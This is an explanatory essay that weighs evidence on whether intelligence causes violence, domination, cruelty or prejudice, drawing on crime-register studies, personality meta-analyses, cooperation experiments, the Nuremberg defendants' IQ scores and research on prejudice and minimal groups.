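# Does intelligence lead to destructive behaviour? Evidence from human history, the treatment of animals and great apes

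## What does it mean to say that intelligence causes destruction?

The idea that intelligence leads to destructive behaviour usually starts from observations of human beings. They learn, reason and make tools better than any other animal, and they also do more damage than any other animal, both to one another and to the rest of the living world. Many people infer that human intelligence explains the damage. Philosophers were arguing about this inference long before psychologists, historians and biologists each studied parts of it.

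The damage is well documented. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the research team works. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke et al., 2023) examined conservation records on 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people kill or capture 14,663 of them. Over matching ranges, humans took about 5 to 300 times as many species as each of 19 other predators.

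In *What's so great about human intelligence?*, Justin Gregg (2022) blames human intelligence for destructive behaviour. He argues that our understanding of cause and effect gave us science, and with it weapons of mass destruction and the climate emergency. He adds that language lets us lie, that skill at guessing what others believe gives cult leaders their hold over followers, and that moral reasoning has led societies to justify war and genocide. The Conversation's *What is intelligence?* similarly describes humans as the only species for whom intelligence is an "ethical liability".

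Gregg's examples differ more than they first seem to. A nuclear weapon is a tool, and somebody still has to want to use it. People who burn coal almost never intend to heat the planet. A justification for genocide, however, affects what people are willing to do. Intelligence might cause one of these and not the others, and nobody can find out which without defining "intelligence" and "destruction".

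### What the words mean

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes a 1986 survey in which two psychologists asked two dozen experts and received two dozen different definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that none is widely accepted still.

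The choice of definition matters because some definitions decide the question in advance. In one that Legg and Hutter collected, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined intelligence partly as the capacity to inhibit an instinctive response. By that standard, a man who lashes out is to that extent unintelligent, and "intelligence restrains people" is true whatever people do. Another definition in the collection, by A. Anastasi, can lead to the opposite conclusion. She counted the abilities that survival and advancement require in a particular culture, so where men advance by conquest, a gift for conquest would be intelligence. C. L. Burt wanted a quality that was "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

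The claim can be tested only if intelligence is defined with something like Burt's neutrality about ends. Here, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and find means to ends, whatever those ends are. This is close to the definition that 52 researchers signed in Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1997), which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. In studies of people, researchers measure cognitive ability as a person's score on tests of reasoning, memory or knowledge, often summed up as IQ.

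Some philosophers think the neutrality goes too far. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal, from general intelligence like that of humans, which also includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. If they are right, becoming more intelligent might change people's goals as well as how often they achieve them. Whether it does so in practice should be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

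"Destructive behaviour" covers several things. Violence is the use of physical force to injure or kill. Domination is holding power over others against their interests, whether or not one enjoys it. Cruelty is causing suffering on purpose while knowing that it is suffering. Discrimination is treating someone worse because of the group they belong to. Side-effect harm is harm that someone accepts or ignores while pursuing something else, without seeking it, as when a trawler crew catches fish it has no use for and throws them back dead. One act can be several of these at once, but one can also occur without another. A colonial governor could dominate a million people without using violence himself, and a boy who torments a frog is cruel, though on a very small scale.

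### Motive, means and restraint

Intelligence could affect any of these in three ways. It could supply a motive, making more intelligent beings more inclined to harm or rule others. It could supply means, letting them do more damage in pursuit of whatever they want. Or it could supply restraint, making them hold back more often.

Older writers mostly meant that intelligence supplies the means of destruction. In *Politics*, Aristotle called man the best of animals when perfected and the worst when separated from law and justice, because armed injustice is more dangerous. Kopff, in *“The Man with Arms” at Aristotle, Politics 1.2.1253a34*, notes that scholars have usually read these arms as a metaphor, for example for practical wisdom and virtue, but he thinks Aristotle meant literal weapons. On either reading, an unjust man uses the arms, but his injustice comes from something else. Richard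 Heinberg (2025) makes a modern version of this point in his newsletter *MuseLetter*, arguing that both clever and dull people can be generous or mean, but the clever ones can hurt far more people when they are cruel.

David Hume went furthest in separating reason from motive. He held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, the subject of 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021). On this view, we use reason to work out how to get what we want, but the want itself cannot be contrary to reason. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argue that intelligence, like horns, does not give an animal a drive to dominate.

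Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, agreed that intelligence and wit become harmful when the will behind them is bad. He also saw a difficulty for anyone who hopes that intelligence will restrain people. Self-control and calm deliberation look like virtues, yet the coolness of a villain makes him "far more dangerous". Someone can control their impulses and still do harm, as a poisoner does by waiting a month for the right opportunity.

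Intelligence can make agents less likely to wish harm and still increase the harm they do, if it also lets each of them reach more victims. Let *w* be the share of agents who wish to harm others and *n* the number of victims each of them can reach, so that the expected harm per agent is *w* × *n*. Suppose that in a less intelligent population 10% wish to harm and each can reach 10 victims, which gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 victim per agent. In a more intelligent population only 1% wish to harm, but each can reach 10,000 victims, which gives 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The more intelligent agents are a tenth as likely to be malicious but do 100 times the harm. A researcher who used questionnaires to measure malice would report that intelligence makes agents kinder, while one who counted victims would report that it makes them deadlier, even though both measured correctly.

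Restraint also multiplies the harm by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of intended harms that agents hold back from. If the clever agents hold back nine times in ten, they still average 10 victims each. To match the dull population's average of 1, they would have to hold back 99 times in 100.

The calculation so far counts only deliberate harm. Suppose that agents who wish nobody ill still injure 2% of those within their reach through their ordinary activities. This adds 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18 victims per agent in the dull population and 0.99 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 198 in the clever one, which is nearly twice the deliberate harm there.

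(The reach of 10,000 does most of the work here. If each clever agent could reach fewer than 100 victims, the clever population would do less deliberate harm than the dull one. How much intelligence really adds to reach, and how much it takes away from the wish to harm, are matters of fact.)

### Persons, periods and species

People make the claim at three levels, often switching between them without noticing. One can compare individuals, and ask whether those with higher test scores commit more violence. One can compare periods, as Verdoux (2010) did in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank. He pointed to an apparently strong correlation between humanity's growing intellectual capacities and its growing capacity to destroy itself. One can also compare species, as Gregg does.

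A finding at one of these levels need not hold at another. Suppose that in an earlier period, each person in the lower-scoring half of the population does 2 units of harm and each person in the higher-scoring half does 1. In a later period, everyone scores higher and has better weapons, and the figures are 40 and 20. Within each period, the cleverer half does half as much harm as the other half. Between the periods, average ability rises and average harm rises twentyfold, from 1.5 to 30 units per person. It would be wrong to conclude from that rise that cleverer individuals do more harm. Statisticians call this mistake, inferring how individuals behave from group figures, the ecological fallacy. In the other direction, a study showing that bright people get into fewer fights does not show that a brighter species would be gentler.

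The word "intelligence" also changes meaning depending on what is being compared. Gignac and Szodorai define it as a person's maximal capacity to achieve goals that are new to them, and they separate it from achievement and expertise. Much of what distinguishes a bomber crew from a line of archers is expertise, or discoveries the crew inherited from other people. No common IQ test exists for different species, so biologists use other measures, such as brain size or success at puzzles. Comparisons between people, between periods and between species may therefore measure three different things.

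### Correlation, confounding and a sample of one

Most of the evidence comes as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 the plotted points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that its straight-line relation with the other accounts for, which here is about a fifth. So even how much people use their intelligence day to day depends on a good deal besides how intelligent they are, and we should expect intelligence to be still more weakly linked to violence or kindness.

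Two things can be correlated without one causing the other, because a third factor, called a confounder, may cause both. If lead in a town's water supply lowered children's test scores and also made them impulsive, children with low scores would tend to be more violent even if reasoning ability had no effect on violence. Researchers try to account for this by comparing people who are alike in the suspected confounder, such as children who drank the same water. This works only for confounders they have thought of and measured.

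The effect of intelligence is even harder to isolate when comparing species. Humans differ from other animals in intelligence, but also in having language, hands, farms, trade and a population in the billions, and any of these could account for part of the damage. Only one species has advanced technology, so there is no way to tell which of its unusual traits caused the destruction. If five other lineages had built industrial civilisations and three had left their forests standing, the argument from human destructiveness would look quite different.

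Two kinds of comparison partly avoid this problem. One leaves humans out and asks whether, among apes or mammals generally, the more intelligent species kill more. Biologists have many such cases and can test rival explanations, such as competition over mates. The other compares humans who use different technology. Darimont and colleagues offer a rough version, citing a worldwide analysis of some 800,000 kill records from present-day subsistence hunters. The records included 504 vertebrate species, about 3.3% of the number that humans as a whole exploit. Technology and commerce do not explain the whole gap, because subsistence hunters are relatively few and kill records leave out animals caught as pets. But a difference in brains can hardly explain it, since subsistence hunters and other people belong to the same species.

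Darimont and colleagues nonetheless attribute the whole predatory niche to advanced cognition and cooperative hunting, without which trawlers would not exist. The two points are compatible because intelligence can be necessary for a kind of harm without predicting how much of it intelligent beings will do. Literacy, similarly, is necessary for forgery but doesn't predict how much of it literate people will commit.

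### What would count as evidence

To support the motive claim, a study has to separate the desire to harm from the ability to harm. Evidence for the claim would be that people with higher intelligence scores hurt a stranger more often than other people given the same power over him, or more often say that some groups should rule others. Finding that they do so less often, or equally often, would count against it. Death tolls are nearly useless here because they depend on both desire and ability.

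Death tolls are the right evidence for testing the claim that intelligence gives people the means to destroy, provided that we also know something about what people want to do. The best support would be damage that grows with knowledge and technology while the share of people who want to do damage stays flat or falls. The claim would be in doubt if the worst harms turned out to need little ingenuity, or if intelligence improved defence, medicine and rescue as fast as it improved weapons. Intelligence also helps people who want to prevent harm, and the claim alone does not establish which side gains more.

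Restraint is the hardest to observe, because it consists of things that did not happen. Evidence for it would be that more intelligent people hold back more than others under the same provocation and with the same chance of getting away with it. A low conviction rate is not enough, because clever offenders may simply avoid getting caught. Kant's villain shows that patience is not the same as kindness, and if Gregg is right that moral reasoning helps people justify atrocities, then the ability that ought to restrain them sometimes removes a restraint. There are also examples of people holding back. Darimont and colleagues point to oral histories and archaeological remains indicating that Indigenous fisheries sustained their harvests of Pacific herring over millennia, before industrial fishing depleted the stocks. The people who ran those fisheries could have taken more fish in a given year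 than they did.

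## Are more intelligent people more violent or more eager for power?

Sweden and Finland have the best records for comparing individuals, because their armies gave most young men an intelligence test and their courts recorded which of them later broke the law. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the test results of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 to their convictions up to 2009. The army tested the men at about 18 and scored them on a nine-point scale with an average of 5.

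Across the whole scale, men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction for violence. Among the brothers in the data, men with no such conviction averaged 5.2 and men with at least one averaged 3.8, a gap equivalent to about 10 IQ points. Men convicted of homicide and men convicted of robbery both averaged 3.6.

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) found much the same among Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records. *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) quotes the paper's main figures. Among 21,513 men, those in the three lowest of nine bands of intelligence scores were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as those in the three highest. Offending fell in a nearly straight line as scores rose, except at the two ends. It rose slightly among the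 men with the highest scores, and the men with the lowest scores offended slightly less than those just above them, possibly, Thompson suggests, because carers were supervising them.

These differences in risk are large, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular man will be violent. In the Swedish data, only 6.6% of full brothers had a violent conviction, so most low scorers had none. *Analysis of the intelligence quotient and its contribution to reactive violence*, the newest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), also finds a weak link. Dolan (2026), in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, reports that Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues at the University of Valencia pooled 131 studies covering 33,118 people. The correlations between intelligence and aggressive behaviour ran from −0.09 to −0.20. Squaring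 them shows that intelligence accounts for about 1% to 4% of the variation in aggressive behaviour. According to a summary of the paper, the average IQ was about 95 in the violent groups and 103 in the comparison groups.

The link was mainly with reactive aggression, an impulsive response to provocation, such as punching someone over an insult. Proactive aggression is planned and has a purpose, as in an ambush. Romero-Martínez thinks that people with fewer cognitive resources find it harder to handle stress and talk their way out of a conflict. If so, a clever man who walks away from an insult may be just as angry as one who throws a punch. The link would then be evidence about restraint, and we still wouldn't know whether intelligence changes how much people want to hurt each other.

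### Do clever offenders escape conviction?

Courts only convict people whom the police catch. Frisell and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of their result, since less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, less deceptive and worse at getting through an interrogation. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, also accepts that clever criminals are somewhat better at avoiding arrest, but doubts that this explains the whole pattern.

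If the top and bottom groups in Finland committed felonies equally often, an offender in the bottom group would have to be 3.6 times as likely to be convicted as one in the top group. That seems implausible for a brawl in front of witnesses, but more plausible for fraud, where planning does more to hide the crime.

A better test is to ask people what they have done. *Association between intelligence quotient and violence perpetration in the English general population* (Jacob, Haro and Koyanagi, 2018) uses a 2007 national survey that asked adults whether they had been in a physical fight or deliberately hit anyone in the past five years. Archer's magazine article *Violent Crime & Intelligence* quotes the results. Of 6,872 participants, 8.8% said yes. The odds of saying yes were more than twice as high for people with an estimated IQ below 90 as for those with an estimated IQ between 120 and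 129, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, childhood adversity, mental illness and other factors.

The survey asked people about fights instead of counting arrests, so skill at evading the police can't explain the result, but it has other weaknesses. It estimated IQ by having people read aloud 50 irregularly spelled words, which measures vocabulary better than reasoning. Its single question about fights doesn't distinguish attackers from people defending themselves. Intelligent people may also be better at knowing which answers look bad, although they have much less reason to lie to a survey than to a detective.

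Oleson and Chappell's *Self-reported violent offending among subjects with genius-level IQ scores*, by contrast, found that 465 people with extremely high scores reported more violent offending than 756 people with average ones. However, its list of eight "violent crimes" included carrying a concealed weapon, constructing an explosive device and attempting suicide, none of which requires attacking anybody else. A teenager who built an explosive out of curiosity would count as a violent offender. The finding fits the slight rise at the top of the Finnish curve, so the decline in offending may well stop at some high level of ability, but people at that level are too rare to change the overall pattern.

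### Poverty and family

A bad childhood may also explain the link between low test scores and violence, since it could both lower a boy's score and make him violent. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the town, the link hardly changed. But tax records are a crude measure of childhood, and they don't show whether anyone read to the boy or hit him.

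The researchers therefore compared brothers who grew up together, because they share their parents, their neighbourhood and most of their family's financial ups and downs. If those things produced the whole link, the brother with the lower intelligence score would be no more likely to have a criminal conviction than the other.

Their statistical model, called a probit model, treats the tendency to offend as a bell curve, with a conviction for anyone beyond a certain point on it:

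P(conviction) = Φ(*a* − *b* × score)

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, *a* sets the overall level of offending and *b* measures how strongly the test score matters. Among unrelated men, *b* was 0.19. If 6% of men with the average score of 5 have a violent conviction, the model gives about 12% for men who score 3 and under 3% for men who score 7. Between full brothers, *b* fell to 0.10, which gives about 9% and 4%. About half of the effect of a higher score therefore remains when brothers are compared.

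Part of the fall comes from luck in the test scores, such as a bad night's sleep, rather than from removing the influence of the family. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so luck makes up a larger share of the difference between two brothers' scores than between two strangers' scores, and this weakens any measured link with crime. Frisell and colleagues calculated that if the test was as reliable as similar tests usually are, luck alone would have reduced *b* to between 0.14 and 0.17. The further fall to 0.10 suggests that something the brothers shared had produced part of the original link.

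The results for half-brothers fit this explanation. The coefficient was 0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, which could be due to chance, and 0.13 for those who grew up together, which probably was not. Frisell and colleagues suspect that parenting, including neglect and abuse, plays a role, but they had no data on it.

Two earlier sibling comparisons found no significant link between intelligence and offending within families, but both were small. One compared 105 delinquents with their siblings in 1936, and the other studied 411 London twins.

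Comparing brothers also doesn't rule out some other explanations. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and impulsiveness is partly heritable. A boy could inherit more impulsiveness than his brother, which could make him rush through the test and score lower, and also get into more fights. The army tested the men at 18, while criminal responsibility in Sweden starts at 15, so in some cases truancy and delinquency may have come first and lowered the score. But this can't fully explain the link, because intelligence before school age also predicts adult crime.

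In studies that follow children for many years, above-average intelligence is associated with less offending mainly among children who face other serious risks. Among low-risk children, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because few of them offend anyway. Sofi Oskarsson and colleagues compared siblings across a whole population to study what protects the children of people with criminal convictions. In AlphaGalileo's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025), she concludes that strengthening children's cognitive and psychological abilities early can reduce the risk of crime.

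### Callous and manipulative personalities

Crime is a poor measure of the wish to harm, because a cruel manager can make employees miserable without breaking a law. Psychologists have therefore studied three personality traits called the "dark triad". Psychopathy combines superficial charm with a lack of remorse and a tendency to antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others, with no firm moral standards. Narcissism is a feeling of superiority and an urge to dominate others.

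*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found no consistent relation between intelligence and any of the three Dark Triad traits across 48 samples. This gave little support to either of the hypotheses it tested. The first, which it named the "evil genius" hypothesis, is that more intelligent people have more of these traits. That would be reasonable to expect, since manipulation is hard to do well, and early theorists connected psychopathy with high intelligence, according to *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits at age 48* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020). The second, "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantages.

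Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, repeated the exercise with 143 studies and got these correlations with intelligence:

| Trait | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.08 | 34,253 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 2,634 |

Only the correlation for psychopathy differed reliably from zero. It came from the part that covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime, while the part that covers charm, manipulation and grandiosity had no relation to intelligence. This matches the findings on violence, where intelligence was linked to impulsive attacks.

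Results vary considerably around these averages. When Michels pooled the raw scores of 966 people from seven studies, most of them with high psychopathy scores, the correlation was −0.32. The individual studies had usually given about −0.1. He suggests that single studies may cover too narrow a range of people to show the full relation, but he trusts the larger meta-analysis more. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological tests online, found stronger links between cognitive ability and dark traits in its own data than either meta-analysis had, and couldn't say why. Another problem is that skilled manipulators have every reason not to admit to Machiavellianism on a questionnaire.

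Still, two large reviews did not find that callousness is more common among highly intelligent people than among less intelligent people. This is only partly reassuring, because if callousness is about equally common at every level of intelligence, some callous people will be highly intelligent. Kant had these people in mind when he wrote about the coolness of a villain.

### Cooperation when cheating pays

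Experiments can do something that surveys can't, which is to give everyone the same chance to exploit somebody else. Economists often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

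| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **You defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

If the game is played once, defecting is better whatever the other player does. A defector gets 50 instead of 48 if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other player defects. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 25 each, when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

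Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the match. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect from the start, you get 50 once and then 25 a round, so you can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Defecting earns you 2 extra points in the first round, but you can expect to lose 69 over the later rounds.

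The researchers gave students a test of abstract reasoning and then, without telling them, sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. As they played more matches, cooperation rose until it was nearly universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but that effect faded.

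The difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%. A match then lasted two rounds on average, and cooperating with the same partner earned 96 points, compared with 75 for defecting. Cooperating was still better if the partner could be trusted, but the risk was much harder to justify. Someone who starts by cooperating with a partner who always defects earns 13 points less than if they had defected from the start. That risk is worth taking if at least 16% of partners will cooperate in return in the longer matches, or at least 38% in the shorter ones.

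The clever students probably cooperated because they had learned that it benefited them, not out of greater kindness. They cooperated less when the benefit was smaller. The groups also behaved much alike in games that offered no short-term temptation to cheat, which suggests that the clever students' advantage was the ability to see past an immediate gain.

In *Intelligence as a bad*, PhilGoetz (2012) drew the opposite conclusion from a computer simulation in which small neural networks played similar games. He read the results as showing that more intelligent players cooperate less, and compared intelligence to pollution because it benefits the individual at society's expense. The commenter gwern replied that evidence from humans makes intelligence look more like vaccination, which also protects other people. The experiments support gwern's view for repeated games between people.

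However, they support him only where both players can retaliate. The students cooperated because a cheated partner could punish them in the next round. Villagers with spears can do little to punish a conqueror with rifles. If clever people cooperate only out of calculation, that calculation gives the villagers no protection.

### Wanting power and gaining it

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which also uses Swedish enlistment tests, covered all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament and found that they were on average clearly more intelligent than the people they represented. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so a privileged family doesn't explain the difference. Scores rose with the level of office, from ordinary councillors to mayors and members of parliament. People who doubt that intelligence breeds ambition often say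 that those who seek power are rarely the smartest, and these results are some evidence against that.

Swedish doctors outscored members of parliament, so the popular claim that the very cleverest people mostly choose careers outside politics is literally true. But this does not mean that people with power are less intelligent than average.

None of this shows whether more intelligent people want power more. To hold office, a person has to want it enough to stand, then a party has to put them high on its list and voters have to support that party. Intelligence could help at the later stages without affecting the first. Swedish candidates who won seats scored higher than those who stood and lost, as we would expect if parties and voters prefer able people. Even standing for office is an imperfect sign of ambition, because some people stand to get a bus route restored or because their local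 party needs another name on the list.

The personality studies come closer to measuring the desire for power. Narcissism includes an urge to dominate, and its correlation with intelligence was about zero. Michels cites evidence that narcissists overestimate their own intelligence more than other people do, so the desire for power may be linked more to believing one is highly intelligent than to actual intelligence. The evidence suggests that ability helps people gain power but does little to make them want it. But the Swedish results come from a peaceful democracy, and nobody has comparable test scores for warlords and dictators.

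### Educated perpetrators

Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist, tested the intelligence of the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg in 1945 and published the results in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). The 21 defendants had an average IQ of 128, which about 3% of people exceed. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, scored 143 and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106, which is still above average.

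Formal education did not keep people from taking part in the killing either. In January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law.

These cases refute the idea that a sufficiently intelligent or educated person could not take part in genocide. Göring and the eight men with doctorates at Wannsee all did, and one clear counterexample is enough to disprove a claim of that kind.

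The cases don't show that intelligence causes atrocity. The Allies put these men on trial because they had held high office, and high office selects for ability in most countries, as it does in Sweden. We would expect the ministers and admirals of a government that never murdered anyone to score well too. To test whether intelligence played a part, we would need to know whether the cleverer German officials were more willing to join in than others of the same rank, and we can't tell that from Gilbert's scores.

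If anything, the scores of the Nuremberg defendants count slightly against the idea that intelligence makes people murderous. The three men whom the tribunal acquitted, including Schacht, had an average IQ of 136, while the eleven whom it sentenced to death averaged 126. The highest scorer was acquitted and the lowest was hanged. With so few men this means very little, and a more intelligent defendant may simply have defended himself better.

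The cases also show a gap in research on crime that relies on conviction records. These records include a man who assaults a stranger outside a bar, but they would have missed the men at Wannsee for as long as the Nazis held power, because the state that ran the courts had also ordered the killing. Wilhelm Stuckart, who attended the meeting, had co-written a legal commentary on the Nazi race laws. At Wannsee he raised the administrative burden of dealing with people of partly Jewish descent and proposed sterilising them by force.

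## Does intelligence make people less prejudiced?

Wilhelm Stuckart was a highly educated racist, but one man can't show whether racism is more or less common among intelligent people. Some of the best evidence comes from two long-running British studies, which tested children's intelligence at age 10 or 11 and asked the same people about race at 30 or 33. One study followed people born in one week of March 1958, and the other followed people born in one week of April 1970. Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, analysed data on 15,874 of these people, who had responded to five statements such as "I wouldn't mind working with people from other races".

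Children with higher intelligence scores expressed less racism as adults. The correlations ran from −0.17 to −0.29, depending on sex and year of birth. Adjusting for education and social class reduced the link by more than half among women born in 1958 but only slightly among women born in 1970. Some of the link remained for men and women in both birth years.

Hodson and Busseri also reported that 62% of the boys and 65% of the girls born in 1970 with below-median intelligence went on to express above-median racism. These percentages come from a formula, not from counting people. The formula adds half of the correlation between intelligence and racism to 50%, so a correlation of 0.24 becomes 62%. If intelligence and racism both follow bell curves, the real shares would be about 58% and 59%. "Above-median" also doesn't mean "racist", since about half of any population is above its own median,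 however tolerant it is.

*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) pooled 23 samples with 27,011 people, including the two British ones. The average correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice was −0.19, or −0.17 after a correction for possible unpublished studies. It was stronger for ethnocentrism, a general dislike of other ethnic groups (−0.28), than for prejudice against particular groups (−0.16).

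A correlation of −0.19 means that ability accounts for just under 4% of the variation in prejudice. If you picked two people at random, the one with the higher ability score would be less prejudiced about 56% of the time. The link between ability and aggression is about as strong, and neither is much use for judging an individual.

### Why ability and prejudice might be linked

Hodson and Busseri think that less intelligent people are drawn to socially conservative beliefs because they offer order and stability, and that these beliefs then encourage prejudice. In three of their four British groups, conservative beliefs accounted for more than 90% of the link between intelligence and racism. In the fourth, women born in 1970, they accounted for 41%. But the studies measured beliefs and racism at the same age, so the data can't show which came first. A man who already disliked immigrants might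 have become conservative for that reason.

They also reanalysed data on 254 American students. Those with weaker abstract reasoning tended to be more prejudiced against gay people (−0.36). Authoritarian attitudes accounted for 44% of that link. Personal contact accounted for another 11%, because students who reasoned better knew more gay people.

Intelligent people may just be better at hiding their prejudices. Onraet and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because it takes little intelligence to see which answer to a blunt question about race is respectable. They add that young children, who speak more freely, show similar correlations. This second argument is weak because the studies they cite tested only 20 to 53 children each, and the largest sample of children in their list, with 395, had a correlation of 0.06 in the opposite direction.

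### Prejudice against whom?

Most of these studies asked about ethnic minorities, immigrants or gay people. In 2016, Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford used a survey in which 5,914 Americans had rated a much wider range of groups from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The survey measured cognitive ability with a ten-word vocabulary test. Stewart-Williams, in *Intelligence and Prejudice*, considers the test a serviceable stand-in for IQ, but Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that it was neither a perfect nor a complete measure.

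People with lower scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups that people don't choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were colder towards conservative and conventional groups. According to Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and So Are You*, these included Christian fundamentalists, big business, the military and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. Overall, the two sets of people were about equally biased.

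The choice of groups can therefore decide the result. Suppose a high scorer gives immigrants 65 and the Tea Party 35, while a low scorer gives both 50. The high scorer looks more tolerant if the survey asks only about immigrants, the low scorer does if it asks only about the Tea Party, and both average 50 if it asks about both groups. A survey with four groups like immigrants and one like the Tea Party would put the high scorer ahead, 59 to 50. Brandt and Crawford (2019), in *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice*, think the earlier research was incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest asking members of the public to name the groups in their society and using those.

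One of Stewart-Williams's readers objected that disliking people for a belief they have chosen isn't the same as disliking them for their skin colour. Someone who thinks fundamentalism does harm has a reason, possibly a good one, to feel cold towards fundamentalists. This is a fair objection to calling both attitudes "prejudice", and a low thermometer rating is much milder than wanting to hurt anybody. But hostility to people for their beliefs or choices can't be assumed to be harmless. People have burned heretics and shot class enemies, and both groups were defined at least partly by what they believed or did.

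Later work also gives little reason to think that cognitive ability protects people from political hostility. In *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, people with higher ability expressed more animosity towards opposing political groups. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first intuitive answer, did not predict how much animosity people expressed.

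### Favouring a group that means nothing

Real groups have histories and conflicting interests, so people may dislike them for many reasons. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to discriminate. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), he and three colleagues described experiments with 14- and 15-year-old schoolboys from Bristol.

In the first experiment, 64 boys estimated how many dots had flashed up on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", although they had assigned the groups at random. In the second, 48 boys said which of two sets of abstract paintings they preferred. The experimenters then told each boy he was in a group that liked Paul Klee or one that liked Wassily Kandinsky, but they had assigned these groups at random too.

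Each boy then sat alone and divided points, worth small sums of money, between pairs of other boys. He knew only their code numbers and their groups. He could never give points to himself, and he had no way of knowing whether he was rewarding a friend. He had to choose one column from a table such as this, which shows five of the thirteen columns:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boy in own group** | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
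| **Boy in other group** | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

A boy who wanted the most money for his own group would choose the last column, which also gives the two recipients the largest total. A boy who wanted to be fair would choose the middle. The only reason to choose a column further left is to put his own group ahead. The first column gives his group a lead of 6 points, but the group gets 12 points fewer than it would in the last column.

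Many of the boys were fair, at least in part, but they also tended to put their own group ahead, even when that meant their group got less money. Billig and Tajfel (1973) later told boys that chance had decided the groups, and the boys still favoured their own.

None of the boys in Bristol could win a mate, help a relative or settle an old score by doing this, though competition over reproduction might still explain why humans evolved a readiness to take sides. Taking sides doesn't require an adult's intelligence. When Yarrow Dunham, Andrew Baron and Susan Carey (2011) gave five-year-olds T-shirts of different colours at random, the children preferred unfamiliar children who wore their own colour.

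Critics have questioned why the boys favoured their own group. The experimenters had told them almost nothing except who was in which group, so the boys may have guessed that they were supposed to use this information. They may also have expected favours in return, since each boy's payment depended on what the others gave him. If he thought that boys in his group would favour each other, it made sense to do the same. David Karp and colleagues (1993) tested this second explanation by telling some participants in Japan that they would receive a fixed payment whatever anyone else did. Those participants did not favour their own group.

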